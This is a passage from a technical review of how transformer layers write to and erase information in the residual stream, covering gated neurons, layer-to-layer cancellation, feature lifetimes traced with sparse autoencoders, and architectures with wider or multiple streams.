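If a neuron's input and output directions are the same, the last two factors have the same sign, because x is essentially a rescaled h′. The gate then determines the sign of the neuron's term, so closed gates produce the slight weakening that *Closed Gates Leak* describes.

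Suppose 100 such neurons have equally strong readings. Five have open gates with an input of 2, for which Swish gives 1.76. The other 95 have closed gates with an input of −1, for which Swish gives −0.27. The open gates contribute 5 × 1.76 = 8.8 and the closed ones 95 × −0.27 = −25.7, for a total of about −17. The layer therefore writes against the stream even though all 100 neurons count as enrichment neurons. At these values, the total is positive only if at least 14 gates are open.

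If closed gates often outweigh open ones in early-middle layers, both measurements are right, and much of the negative phase comes from neurons that strengthen features when they are open. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* also gives some support to this explanation. It calculated how a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B responds to small changes in its input, given the gates' actual state, and found that the layer partly opposed the change along about 3,000 of 4,096 directions. The calculation also included attention, so it can't establish that closed gates are responsible.

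GPT-2 shows the opposite mismatch. Its depletion neurons are mostly in earlier layers, but its neighbouring layers don't systematically oppose each other. So in GPT-2, as in Llama, the classes that researchers assign to neurons from their weights don't predict what whole layers do. The Phi-3 models are based on the design of Llama 2, which has gated neurons, yet their neighbouring layers don't systematically oppose each other either, so gates alone can't explain why layers oppose each other in some models and not in others.

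A median over neurons also gives a neuron that fires on one token in a million the same weight as one that fires on every second token. If the early-middle layers had a few very active depletion neurons, a layer's output could oppose the residual stream even though the median was well above zero. In late layers, a few strongly active neurons could give the output a positive cosine with the stream even though the typical neuron leans towards depletion.

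Neurons in the same layer can also cancel each other's outputs. *RACE* (2026) notes that a neuron may be highly active but contribute little to its layer's output because other neurons cancel most of what it writes. Classifying neurons one at a time therefore can't show what the layer does as a whole.

### What a negative cosine with the whole stream can hide

The cosine has weaknesses of its own. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to interpret under superposition and misses newly written features, but even without these problems it doesn't measure how much a layer erases. Suppose the stream contains 50 perpendicular features, each of length 1, so its total length is about 7.1. Three layers could act on it as follows:

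| What the layer does | Cosine with the stream |
|---|---|
| Erases one feature completely | −0.14 |
| Shrinks every feature by 2% | −1 |
| Erases one feature and doubles two others | +0.08 |

A layer that shrinks everything slightly gets a cosine of −1, the lowest possible, though it removes hardly anything. A layer that erases one feature and strengthens two others gets a positive cosine. The positive cosines in the second half of the network therefore show only that strengthening outweighs erasure, not that erasure has stopped.

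He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, separate these effects by splitting an update into a part along the stream and a part perpendicular to it:

h_next = (1 + α)h + Δ⊥

A negative cosine means that α is negative, so the part of the update along the stream shrinks everything in the stream by the same factor, including features that later layers still use. Deleting one particular feature also requires a perpendicular part, to restore all the others. Uniform shrinkage alone doesn't change the next sublayer's input, because normalisation undoes it. The shrinkage only makes the new content in Δ⊥ larger relative to the old content, much as dilution does.

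When He and colleagues removed the perpendicular part in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the model's predictions broke down completely. Removing the parallel part did far less damage, though removing it from attention outputs lowered scores on a range of tasks. The parallel part, which determines the sign of the cosine, therefore seems to matter much less for the model's predictions than the perpendicular part.

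Negative cosines can also arise from anisotropy, the tendency of streams at different token positions to point in broadly the same direction. A layer that always writes against this shared direction would have a negative cosine at every position, even if it removed no information about the text. Subtracting the average stream at each layer before calculating the cosines would test for this.

### Does the location favour one explanation?

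The negative phase comes early enough to fit the capacity explanation well, but it is less obvious why space would stop being a problem at the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers work largely independently of each other. They suggest that the stream must therefore hold all the information these layers use at once, which could make its width a bottleneck. If the stream is fullest in the second half, clearing space should be at least as useful there as in the first half.

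If information is useful only for a while, layers should remove it soon after its last use or before it can distort the output. They might remove information about parts of words in the early layers, intermediate answers in the middle layers, and anything that would distort the prediction in the final layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that their late depletion neurons do this last kind of removal, which Lad and colleagues call residual sharpening. Both measurements fit this explanation, but they support it only weakly because almost any other pattern would have fitted it too.

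If layers erase information to correct earlier estimates, they should do so wherever the model revises its estimates most. This fits a network whose first half makes large changes to the stream and whose second half strengthens a mostly settled estimate. Suppression of overconfident predictions should instead happen late, because the model must form a prediction before it can suppress it. There is some evidence for this in OLMo-7B. Of the 243 typical depletion neurons, 51% write in directions that strongly affect the scores of particular next tokens, compared with 0.8% of all neurons. But neurons that write in such directions cluster in the last layers anyway, so it would be fairer to compare the depletion neurons with other neurons in the same layers.

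If layers only diluted old content by adding unrelated content, their cosines would be near zero and there would be no negative phase. Dilution therefore can't explain the first half of the network, and in the second half layers seem to reinforce old content more than they dilute it.

Neither measurement separates the explanations well. The cosines favour capacity or correction over late suppression as the reason for most negative writing, but only if the negative phase reflects the removal of particular features. To check this, one could run a single model on a single set of texts and split the MLP's dot product with the stream by neuron class. If most of the negative total came from enrichment neurons with closed gates, the first half of the network would mainly be shrinking the stream's contents. If it came from neurons that reverse particular earlier writes, one could measure the projection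 ratio of those writes at each layer to find where they disappear and which components could have read them before that.

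## Why erasure by the next layer looks wasteful

When one layer writes a feature and the next layer erases it, no later layer can use it directly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* calls this "puzzling from an efficiency standpoint". If a model erases features to free capacity, or because they were useful only for a while, any later layer could erase them, so they could stay until several layers had read them. But in the models the researchers studied, it is mostly the very next layer that writes against a layer's output. Layers further apart don't oppose each other on average.

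One layer uses weights to write a feature, and the next layer uses more weights to detect it and write its negative. Leaving the feature in place would take no weights, because the residual stream keeps whatever no component cancels. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building algorithms into a transformer's weights by hand, compares a transformer to a simple program in which each layer sets some values once and every later layer can read them. Erasing a value after one layer makes it unavailable to nearly all of those later layers.

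This argument holds only if the next layer erases the whole feature, later layers could have used it, and leaving it in the stream would have done no harm. Each of these assumptions may be wrong.

### Counting the readers

Number the sublayers from 0, so that layer n has its attention at sublayer 2n and its MLP at sublayer 2n + 1. If sublayer i writes a feature and sublayer j erases it, the number of sublayers that can read it is

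readers = j − i

The count includes the sublayer that erases the feature, because all of its heads or neurons read the residual stream before it adds its output. Some neurons in an MLP can therefore use a feature while others in that MLP erase it.

An 80-layer model has 160 sublayers, and the MLP of layer 10 is sublayer 21. The table shows how many sublayers can read a feature written in layer 10.

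| Writer | Eraser | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 10 | attention 11 | 1 |
| MLP 10 | MLP 11 | 2 |
| attention 10 | MLP 11 | 3 |
| MLP 10 | none | 138 |

If the MLP of layer 11 erases what the MLP of layer 10 wrote, the feature has 2 of a possible 138 readers, or about 1.4%. By comparison, the head output that Janiak and colleagues studied in GELU-4L lasted for two layers and had 4 of a possible 7 readers.

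These numbers are upper limits, because most of the 138 sublayers might not use the feature even if it stayed. The actual loss depends on how far the sublayers that read a feature usually are from the one that wrote it.

### How much does the next layer erase?

Five of the seven model families in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* showed systematic opposition between neighbouring layers. Over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, the average cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and the lowest values were about −0.4. If two outputs have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second layer removes a fifth of the first layer's output.

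Suppose one layer writes ten perpendicular features of equal size to the residual stream. The next layer could erase part of this by shrinking all ten by 20%, or by deleting two and leaving the other eight alone. If the rest of its output is new content and the two layers' outputs have the same length, the cosine between them is −0.2 either way. But shrinking all ten leaves little waste to explain, because later layers can still read every feature at 80% strength, whereas deleting two means that those two last for only one layer.

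The researchers calculated how a layer in Llama 3.1 8B responds to small changes in its input along the fifty directions, out of 4,096, in which the previous layer's output was largest. A response of −1 means the layer cancels the change exactly, and 0 means it leaves the change alone. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1 and around 0.5. Where they didn't, the responses clustered around 0. The next layer therefore seems to cancel some directions completely while strengthening others.

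So the puzzle applies to part of what a layer writes, though it may be a small part, since the fifty directions together account for only a little over 15% of the variance in the previous layer's output. The calculation also measures only what happens along the original direction. A layer with a response of −1 could be moving the information to a perpendicular direction, where later layers can still use it.

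In another experiment, the researchers scaled the previous layer's output in the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal strength. The next layer opposed the output more as it got stronger, which is good evidence that it was responding to that output. But when they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially in the early layers, whereas a layer that was only erasing should have written nothing in that direction.

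One possible reason for the erasure is overshooting. Suppose the model needs 6 units along some direction, and one layer writes 10 and the next removes 4. Most of the first layer's write is not wasted, because 6 of its 10 units remain for every later layer. If a researcher hides the 10 units from the next layer, that layer may write some or all of the 6 itself. However, removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, so the next layer's response may have more to do with self-repair than with what the layers ordinarily do.

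Other measurements suggest that features vary a lot in how long they last. In 2025, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns a list of feature directions, on the streams from every layer. Individual features were often active at only one layer for a given token, although the researchers had expected them to stay active in later layers. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) used linear maps to predict the features at one layer from the stream at an earlier one. The maps predicted many layer 10 features almost perfectly from one or four layers before, and fewer features over longer distances.

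Neither result measures erasure directly. If a feature's direction shifts between layers, a sparse autoencoder could represent it as two features, one ending and another starting. A linear map can also reconstruct a feature from several others, so a feature it predicts well may not have been in the earlier stream.

### One layer has thousands of readers

A feature that lasts for one layer of Llama-7B can affect thousands of separate calculations, because each layer has 32 attention heads and 11,008 MLP neurons, all with their own weights. Counting sublayers therefore understates how much the feature can be used. Perhaps these calculations extract everything the model needs from it.

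This shows that one layer could be enough, but every later layer has just as many heads and neurons. To test whether one layer is enough in practice, researchers would have to prevent the erasure during training and check whether later layers learned to use the feature. Restoring the feature in a trained model and checking whether predictions improve would not settle the question, because the later layers learned their weights without the feature and would have no way to use it, even if it contained something valuable.

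Attention also lets later token positions read the feature. If the feature is at token 200 of a 1,000-token text, a single attention sublayer can copy it to all 800 later positions, usually in a different direction. The next MLP can then erase the original without affecting the copies. If a researcher looked only at token 200, the feature would seem to disappear after one layer.

But copying can't explain why MLP outputs tend to oppose the attention output just before them. No attention head can read the stream between those two sublayers, so nothing can copy the attention output to another position before the MLP cancels part of it.

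### Some results are needed only once

A sublayer can't use its own output. All the neurons in an MLP read the same input at the same time, and so do the heads in an attention sublayer. If a calculation needs two steps in sequence, one sublayer has to write the intermediate result to the stream so that a later one can read it.

For example, to name the currency of the country where Mount Fuji is, a model might first write a feature for Japan and then use it to write one for the yen. After that, the model may no longer need the Japan feature. The Japan feature wasn't wasted, even though it had only one important reader, because the model needed it to compute the yen feature, which can stay in the stream to the end. The value of a write therefore includes the value of everything that later components compute from it.

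The equality check in Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-designed transformers works the same way. The difference between the two numbers is read only once, but the next layer can clear it without losing anything useful.

But this explains only why a feature might be needed once, not why a model would go on to erase it.

### A sorting model that uses an output once

Good evidence of one-time use comes from a small trained model. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, October 2026) studied transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The models learned to sort lists of different whole numbers from smallest to largest.

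Some of the trained models sorted perfectly without their second attention sublayer. In the others, which needed both, the first head seems to give the second an upper limit for the next number. If the current number is 250 and the limit is 270, the second head can attend mainly to the numbers between them. The second head attended most strongly to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first.

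Gatmiry and colleagues then tested how long these models needed each output. In the 17 models that used both attention sublayers, they subtracted the first attention output from the stream as soon as the first MLP had read it. At least 98.5% of predictions stayed the same in every model, and the average was 99.9%. The second layer and the unembedding could have read this output too, but they hardly needed it.

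The reason seems to be that the first MLP's output contains the information the second attention sublayer needs. In a related test on 15 models, the researchers let the second attention sublayer read only that output. In 13 of them, sorting accuracy fell by at most 0.05%. The other two also used something else in the stream. It was probably the original token embedding, because removing the first attention output hardly changed their predictions either.

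The first MLP's own output was harder to remove in some models. The researchers let both sublayers of the second layer read it, then subtracted it just before the model made its prediction. In 12 of the 17 models, at least 91% of predictions stayed the same. In the other five, only 2% to 47% did, so their predictions still depended on the output being present at the end. Four of these five had the largest vocabulary in the experiment, 1,024 different numbers.

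These results support the idea that an output can be needed for one step and unnecessary afterward. They don't show that the model erases anything, because the researchers removed the output themselves. The models sorted perfectly well with the old output still in the stream, so it seems to have been harmless, and learning to erase it would have done little to reduce the training loss.

The experiment gives a reason to doubt that the first MLP erases the attention output. If it did, the normal residual stream would contain both the output and its negative. Subtracting the output in the experiment would then have left the negative behind, which would probably have changed more predictions, unless later components ignore that direction.

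It is also hard to draw conclusions about larger models from this. In a two-layer transformer, the next layer is also the last, so few later components could have used an output that it erases. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained four-layer models on the same task, the mechanisms from the two-layer models did not carry over neatly.

### When erasing is worth the cost

Suppose that n layers remain after a feature's main use. In each of them, leaving the feature in the stream brings some further value v but causes interference c. Erasing it has a one-off cost k, for the weights that the model could have used for something else. Erasing is then worthwhile when

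n(v − c) < −k

This rule is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real model, and the numbers below are invented. They all use the same units, such as a change in the model's loss.

Suppose a feature adds 0.01 of value per layer and causes 0.02 of interference, while erasing it has a one-time effect of −0.1. With 40 layers left, keeping the feature has a total effect of 40 × (0.01 − 0.02) = −0.4, so erasing it is better. With 5 layers left, the effect of keeping it is only −0.05, which is better than erasing it. The break-even point is 10 layers.

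The rule leaves out the penalty for writing the feature, because that penalty is the same whether or not the model erases the feature later. But the feature must still be worth writing. Say its main use has a benefit of 0.5, and the penalties are 0.1 for writing it, 0.1 for erasing it, and 0.4 for leaving it in place for the remaining 40 layers. The net benefit is then 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3 if the model erases the feature and 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0 if it doesn't, so in this example the write is wasted when the model fails to erase.

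The rule also gives a possible reason for erasing so soon. If the interference is larger than the feature's value in every remaining layer, each layer of delay adds another 0.01 of harm, so the best time to erase the feature is right after its last important use. If that use is in the next layer, the next layer is the right place to erase it.

A single important use much later could make the feature worth keeping. If one of the 40 remaining layers got a value of 0.5 from the feature, and the other 39 still got 0.01 each, the total effect of keeping it would rise from −0.4 to 0.09. It would then be better to keep the feature at least until that layer. So erasure by the next layer looks most wasteful for features that would have an important use many layers later.

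The actual interference may be too small to make erasing worthwhile. This seems to have been true of the old coin results in *Toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*. The models lost those results only when capacity was short enough. In the rule, a shortage of capacity raises the interference c until it outweighs the downside of erasing.

Erasing could also take much less capacity than it seems to. If closed gates weaken old content as a side effect, as *Closed Gates Leak* suggests, the model needs no extra weights to erase it, and k is close to zero. This weakening could continue even where it doesn't help, as long as it does little harm.

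If interference stays the same throughout the network, erasing should help most in the early layers, because more layers remain. This fits the finding that neighbouring layers mostly oppose each other in the first two-thirds of a model. But *Activation Transport Operators* suggests that early layers have room for new features without removing old ones, while later layers delete old information once the stream fills up. The rule would produce that pattern only if the interference from each old feature grew as the stream got more crowded.

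### Guesses that the next layer rejects

The researchers who raised the efficiency puzzle propose an explanation they call "propose-and-reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context. In their example, a layer processing the token "202" in "1,808,202" might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would keep only "million".

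On this account, the model loses little by erasing "hundred" and "thousand" quickly, because they were wrong. It is less obvious why the first layer would write them at all, since it has its own attention heads and could read the context first. One possible reason is that the streams at other positions gain new information in every layer, which heads at "202" can read only in the following layer. Writing several candidates early may be better than waiting for that information.

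Some of the evidence fits this hypothesis. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of neighbouring pairs that oppose each other rises by about one for every 1,000 tokens of earlier text. No pairs oppose each other at the marker that begins the text, where there is no earlier context. But the researchers say they did not test the hypothesis. One test would be to change the context so that a different candidate is right. In "808,202", for example, the next layer should keep "thousand" and remove "million".

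Normalisation could also be responsible. Normalising a layer's input removes information about how large the stream is, so the layer might write too much in order to have enough effect, and the next layer would then remove the excess. But the same erasure appears in Gemma 2, which normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input, and in OLMo 2, which normalises only the output. Normalising the output should make the stream's size easier to predict, so uncertainty about that size is probably not the whole explanation.

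In OLMo 7B, there was no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training, but it had appeared by 21% and kept getting stronger after that. If the opposition were pure waste, we might expect training to remove it, especially with weight decay. Its growth suggests that the weights responsible are useful for something, though the opposition could still be a side effect of whatever that is.

Erasure by the next layer may be the most efficient way for a model to work, or it may result from the standard transformer design. One proposed test is to change the architecture so that neighbouring layers oppose each other less. If the changed model reached a lower loss, that would be evidence that the standard design causes the waste.

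## How many layers use what an earlier layer wrote

Erasing a feature after one layer harms a model more if its layers often read older writes. Researchers have tried to measure how often they do by hiding old writes from later layers and by following individual features through the model.

### Hiding everything older than k layers

A researcher who helped measure the growth of GPT2-XL's residual stream in 2023 expected dilution to make old writes matter less and less, and proposed measuring a model's effective layer horizon. This is the smallest k for which the model works about as well when each layer can read only the outputs of the previous k layers. In a model with a horizon of 1, information could reach the end only if every layer passed it on.

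A colleague tried this on GPT-2 models, which date from 2019. GPT-2 Small seemed too small to have a horizon. In the 48-layer GPT2-XL, the loss was nearly 9 at the smallest k and fell smoothly towards its normal value of 3.14 as k increased. A loss of 9 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 23 normally. The loss fell most steeply between k = 10 and k = 25. (The description of the experiment counts k in sublayers and the chart counts it in layers. If k means sublayers, the steep part covers 5 to 12 layers.)

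GPT2-XL appears to need a lot of information that is ten or more layers old, but the curve is hard to interpret because fewer layers lose anything as k grows. At k = 10, about 37 of the 48 layers miss some earlier output, and at k = 25 only about 22 do. The loss would therefore level off as k grows even if old writes were just as important as recent ones. The researcher who proposed the horizon suggested testing values of k up to 20 and applying the limit only from layer 20 onward. The same layers would then lose something at every k, but the test would leave out the first 20 layers.

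Erasure can also distort the result. Suppose layer 10 adds 2 units along some direction and layer 11 removes 1.8 of them, so layer 20 normally receives 0.2. With k = 9, layer 20 receives only the outputs of layers 11 to 19, which include the −1.8 but not the 2. This could raise the loss even if layer 20 doesn't use the feature.

Some of the damage may also come from losing massive activations. If GPT2-XL depends on them as Llama models do, hiding the early sublayers that write these activations would disrupt attention in every layer that can't read them. Replacing the old outputs with their averages, instead of deleting them, would have avoided this problem.

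### Removing one layer's write

In 2025, Csordás and colleagues tested single layers in much larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped a layer s, so that it added nothing to the stream, and then let the rest of the model run. For each later layer l, they measured

change = ‖Δ_l − Δ′_l‖ / ‖Δ_l‖

where Δ_l = h_{l+1} − h_l is what layer l normally adds to the stream, and Δ′_l is what it adds when layer s is missing. A value of 0 means that layer l writes exactly the same thing either way.

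Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' outputs considerably, but skipping one in the second half had much less effect. Skipping layers only at earlier tokens and measuring the change at later ones isolates what attention carries forward. By this measure too, the second half contributed little to later computation.

The same pattern appears in transformers trained on proteins. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that in a 15-billion-parameter protein model, skipping a large share of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. Models that don't generate output from left to right also had a group of early layers with little effect.

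Skipping a layer doesn't show how long its write lasts, because the effect can also reach later layers through what other layers write. In the example about Mount Fuji's currency, one layer writes a feature for Japan, and the next uses it to write one for the yen. If that next layer also erased the Japan feature, skipping the first layer would still affect every later layer that reads the yen feature. Many layers would seem to use the first layer's write, although it had lasted for only one layer.

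Csordás and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which they removed a layer's write from the input of one later layer and left everything else alone. The later layer received

h′_l = h_l − (h_{s+1} − h_s)

The part in brackets is exactly what layer s added, so any change in layer l's output is a direct effect of that write, not an effect passed on through the layers in between. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the same subtraction on more recent models, mainly from the Qwen3 family. Across its interventions, removing selected components in the middle layers disturbed later computation more than removing components elsewhere.

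In the tests by Csordás and colleagues, layers in the second half again depended little on each other. Layers that did interact weren't always close together, so a layer's output isn't always used only by the next layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also notes that a component's direct effects can skip many layers.

However, the subtraction can exaggerate how much a later layer uses a write that an earlier layer has erased. If only 10% of the write is left and the researcher subtracts all of it, the later layer receives −90% of the write. Its output may change a lot even if the remaining 10% had no effect. A small change is therefore good evidence that the layer doesn't use the write, while a large one is weaker evidence that it does. Subtracting only what is left would be a fairer test:

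h′_l = h_l − r · b

Here b is the written vector and r is its projection ratio just before layer l. If r = 0.1, the later layer would receive 0 along b instead of −0.9.

The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has a similar weakness. It uses gradients to estimate how an earlier component affects a later one, and isolates direct effects by blocking the gradients through all the components in between. This would also block the gradient through an eraser, so the method could credit the earlier component with an effect that the eraser had cancelled.

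Even so, these tests help show where erasing writes might be wasteful. In the second half of a model, erasing a write quickly should waste little, because later layers barely depend on it. But neighbouring layers oppose each other mostly in the first two-thirds, which includes the layers whose writes matter most to later ones, so any serious waste is probably there.

### How strongly one layer depends on the one before

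Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much a layer's output depends on the layer just before it. Let g_i(h) be what layer i adds when it receives the stream h. If layer j comes next, the effect of layer i on layer j is

δ = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

The measure is the length of δ divided by the length of what layer j normally writes. In seven Pythia, OLMo and Amber models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, its average rose from between 0.30 and 0.43 at the start of training, or at the earliest version available, to between 0.52 and 0.80 at the end. Training therefore makes neighbouring layers depend on each other more.

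This dependence includes erasure, because a layer that cancels the previous write also writes something different when that write is missing. A rough calculation suggests that erasure is only part of it. Suppose the ratio is 0.54, as in Pythia-6.9B, the two layers' outputs have the same length, and the next layer responds to a write by cancelling a fifth of it. The cancelling part of the response would have a length of 0.2, and the perpendicular part a length of √(0.54² − 0.2²) ≈ 0.50. Most of the response would therefore be other content that depends on the earlier write, as one would expect if the next layer uses the write as well as partly erasing it. Kim and Lim did not measure the direction of the response, so this is only an illustration.

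They also isolated effects that require three to six consecutive layers to act together. For six layers, the ratio in Pythia-6.9B rose from 0.02 at the start of training to 1.40, while in Amber-7B it reached only 0.37. The ratio can exceed 1 because it combines outputs from many runs with different layers removed. Subtracting one of these joint effects from the stream always damaged predictions more than subtracting a random vector of the same length.

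An effect can span six layers, though, even if no feature lasts that long. Each layer could read only what the previous layer wrote, change it and pass it on. Removing any layer from this chain would still change the result at the end.

### Following features through the layers

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each stream vector as a sum of a few of the feature directions it has learned. Researchers can therefore follow a feature by checking which layers' sums include its direction.

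Most studies train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so it is hard to tell whether a feature in layer 5 is the same as one in layer 6. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training a single autoencoder on all of a model's layers, mainly using Pythia models. Most features were active in only one layer on any given token, but that layer varied between tokens, so most features were active in several layers across 10 million tokens.

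The study summarises these results as variances, not as numbers of layers. For one feature across many tokens, the variance in the layers where it was active was 54% to 88% of the total over all features. For one feature on one token, that variance was about 1% to 10% of the feature's variance across tokens.

We can convert these figures into layers very roughly. If activity is spread evenly over a 24-layer model, the total variance is (24² − 1)/12 ≈ 48. Taking 5% of 70% of that gives a variance of about 1.7 for one feature on one token. A feature that is equally active in four or five consecutive layers has about this variance. But the average would be almost the same if nine out of ten features were active in one layer and the rest in 14. The second possibility fits the single-token results better, but we can't distinguish the two from the averages alone.

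Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, linked features from separate autoencoders into "flow graphs". They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. For each feature in the stream after a layer, they looked for the most similar direction in the stream before that layer and in the outputs of its two sublayers. If the feature resembled only a direction in the earlier stream, it had probably carried over unchanged. If it resembled only one in a sublayer's output, it was probably new, and if it resembled both, the layer had probably processed it.

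After layer 18, fewer features were new and most came from the preceding layer. The matches seem to reflect real dependence, because removing a feature's closest match from the earlier stream switched off the later feature much more often than removing one of its five closest matches at random.

The flow graphs trace where each feature came from, so they don't directly count how many features end at each layer. If a constant share q of features carried over from each layer to the next, the average lifetime would be

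average lifetime = 1 / (1 − q) layers

This gives 2 layers for q = 0.5 and 5 layers for q = 0.8. But q is the share of earlier features that continue, whereas Laptev and colleagues look for the origins of later features. Their method also lets several later features match the same earlier one, so if 80 of 100 later features have a match, far fewer than 80 earlier features may have survived.

The shortest feature lifetimes come from a model that was not trained on language. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. In one with 18 layers, only 2% to 3% of the features in a layer matched a feature in the next. Of the features in the first layer, 98.2% lasted for at most three layers, and none lasted beyond layer 11. The few that lasted more than three layers were much less likely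 to correspond to known biology.

These figures may not carry over to language models. Laptev and colleagues cite earlier work that found that most features in the stream change relatively little from layer to layer. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Lawson and colleagues, because a direction can be in every layer's list of features and still be active in only one layer on a particular token.

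### When a feature only seems to vanish

When a feature in one layer has no match in the next, the next layer may have erased the feature or changed its direction. The table shows what could happen to a feature that a layer wrote as (1, 0).

| What the next layer adds | Resulting vector | Cosine with the original | Projection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Related content, (0, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) | 0.55 | 1 |
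| A move, (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure, (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | undefined | 0 |

If the next layer adds (0, 1.5) whenever the feature is present, an autoencoder will probably learn the combined direction as one feature. All of the original feature is still in the stream, and any later component that reads the first coordinate still receives a 1. But a researcher who requires a cosine of at least 0.7 for a match would conclude that the original feature has ended.

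After a move, later layers can still read the information in its new direction. The information disappears from both coordinates only in the last row. A researcher who tracked features by direction alone could count the last three rows as the same event.

Lawson and colleagues partly checked for such changes with the tuned lens, which applies a learned transformation at each layer to bring its vectors closer to the form they have in the last layer. If all features rotated in the same way between layers, the tuned lens should make them appear in more layers. Features did appear in somewhat more layers on individual tokens, but the overall results were similar, so a shared rotation doesn't seem to explain most of the short lifetimes. However, the transformation is the same for every feature at a given layer, so it can't correct for a feature whose direction changes differently from the others.

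Dilution can also make a feature seem to vanish. The autoencoders that Lawson and colleagues mainly used keep only the 32 most active features at each layer. Suppose a feature ranks 30th after layer 10, and layer 11 then adds three stronger ones. The old feature drops to 33rd and the autoencoder sets it to zero, although no component changed it.

The opposite error is also possible. If one layer erases a feature and the next writes it again, an autoencoder that reads the stream only at the end of each layer may show a gap of one layer. If the attention sublayer erases the feature and the MLP of the same layer restores it, the autoencoder shows no gap at all.

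### How common are one-layer lifetimes?

Features that an autoencoder detects in only one layer seem to be common, at least on individual tokens in Pythia models. Features that the next layer erases could be much rarer, because a feature can also seem short-lived when it changes direction or is diluted. The most direct evidence of next-layer erasure in a large language model is that layers in Llama 3.1 8B completely cancel some of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output. Nobody has published an estimate of the share of features that the next layer erases.

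To make such an estimate, researchers would need to measure both each feature's lifetime and its last use. They could sample features at random and use the projection ratio to find the sublayer that removes each written vector. They could then find the vector's last use by hiding what is left of it from one later sublayer at a time. At the erasing sublayer, they would have to hide it only from the heads or neurons that don't take part in the erasure, so that the erasure still happens. With a sample of 400 features, they could estimate the share with one-layer lifetimes to within about five percentage points.

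The timing of the last use matters because a short-lived feature can still be useful. If hiding short-lived features from the one layer that can read them makes no difference, they were probably of little use, and the question is why the model writes them.

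## What happens when a model gets a wider stream, an erase operation or access to earlier layers

If erasure frees capacity, a model with a wider residual stream should erase less. If layers erase inaccurately because normalisation obscures how much to subtract, adding an accurate erase operation should improve the model's predictions. And if layers erase features that later layers could still use, those later layers should benefit from reading earlier layers' outputs directly. Researchers have trained transformers with each of these changes, though mostly to improve the models rather than to explain erasure.

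| Change to the model | Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Larger stream, all else equal | Lower loss and less erasure | Erasure frees capacity |
| Larger stream, all else equal | Lower loss but as much erasure as before | Another reason for erasing, or new features that fill the space |
| Accurate erase operation | Lower loss | Erasing is useful, for whatever reason |
| Separate channel for the answer | Less erasure near the output | Old content would distort the prediction |
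| Access to earlier layers | Lower loss and heavy use of old writes | Erasure or dilution hides something useful |

If adding an operation lowers the loss, the operation is useful to a model trained with it, but this doesn't show why standard models erase information. The operation may help in some other way, such as by making training easier, and the layers around it may learn to write different features.

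Some of these studies report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Reducing the loss by 0.01 reduces perplexity by about 1%.

### More room in the stream

Widening the stream of a standard transformer also enlarges nearly all its weight matrices. Mak and Flanigan calculate that doubling the stream of a model shaped like GPT-2 Medium would double its parameters and increase its computation by about 94%. Any improvement might therefore come from the extra weights rather than the wider stream itself.

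Their Residual Matrix Transformer avoids this by making the stream at each position a matrix M instead of a vector. A component writes a data vector x under a key vector k:

M_next = M + k xᵀ

Another component reads the data by multiplying the key and the matrix, kᵀM. For example, writing (5, 2) under the key (1, 0) puts (5, 2) in the first row, and writing (1, 4) under the key (0, 1) puts (1, 4) in the second. Reading with (1, 0) still gives exactly (5, 2). If the second key were (0.6, 0.8) instead, it would overlap with the first, and the interference would change the reading to (5.6, 4.4). Longer keys make it easier to keep the overlaps small. Doubling the stream by lengthening the keys adds less than 1% to the model's parameters and computation.

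Mak and Flanigan trained four such models with 46 to 405 million parameters and streams 2.5 to 4 times as large as those of matching standard models. The new design matched the largest standard model's lowest training loss with 25% fewer parameters, 58% less computation and 41% fewer tokens, although training took 4% longer. But the design also changes how components read and write, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stream size. The earlier result, that a larger stream helps even when model size and computation per example stay fixed, is more relevant to the capacity explanation.

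So the size of the stream seems to limit performance, at least in small models. That doesn't mean layers erase features because the stream's size is limited. A component in the new design can still erase a feature only by adding its negative, and better efficiency doesn't show whether components do so less often.

Hyper-connections also add room, by giving the model several parallel residual streams, often four. Each sublayer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and writes its output back to each one with a different weight, and a small matrix mixes the streams. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that in models with four streams, a single stream supplied most of what the sublayers read and received most of what they wrote. From layer 4 onward, that stream also held most of the interpretable features the researchers found.

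The streams hardly mixed after the early layers. When the researchers trained models in which only every sixth mixing matrix could mix the streams, perplexity went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium-sized model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one.

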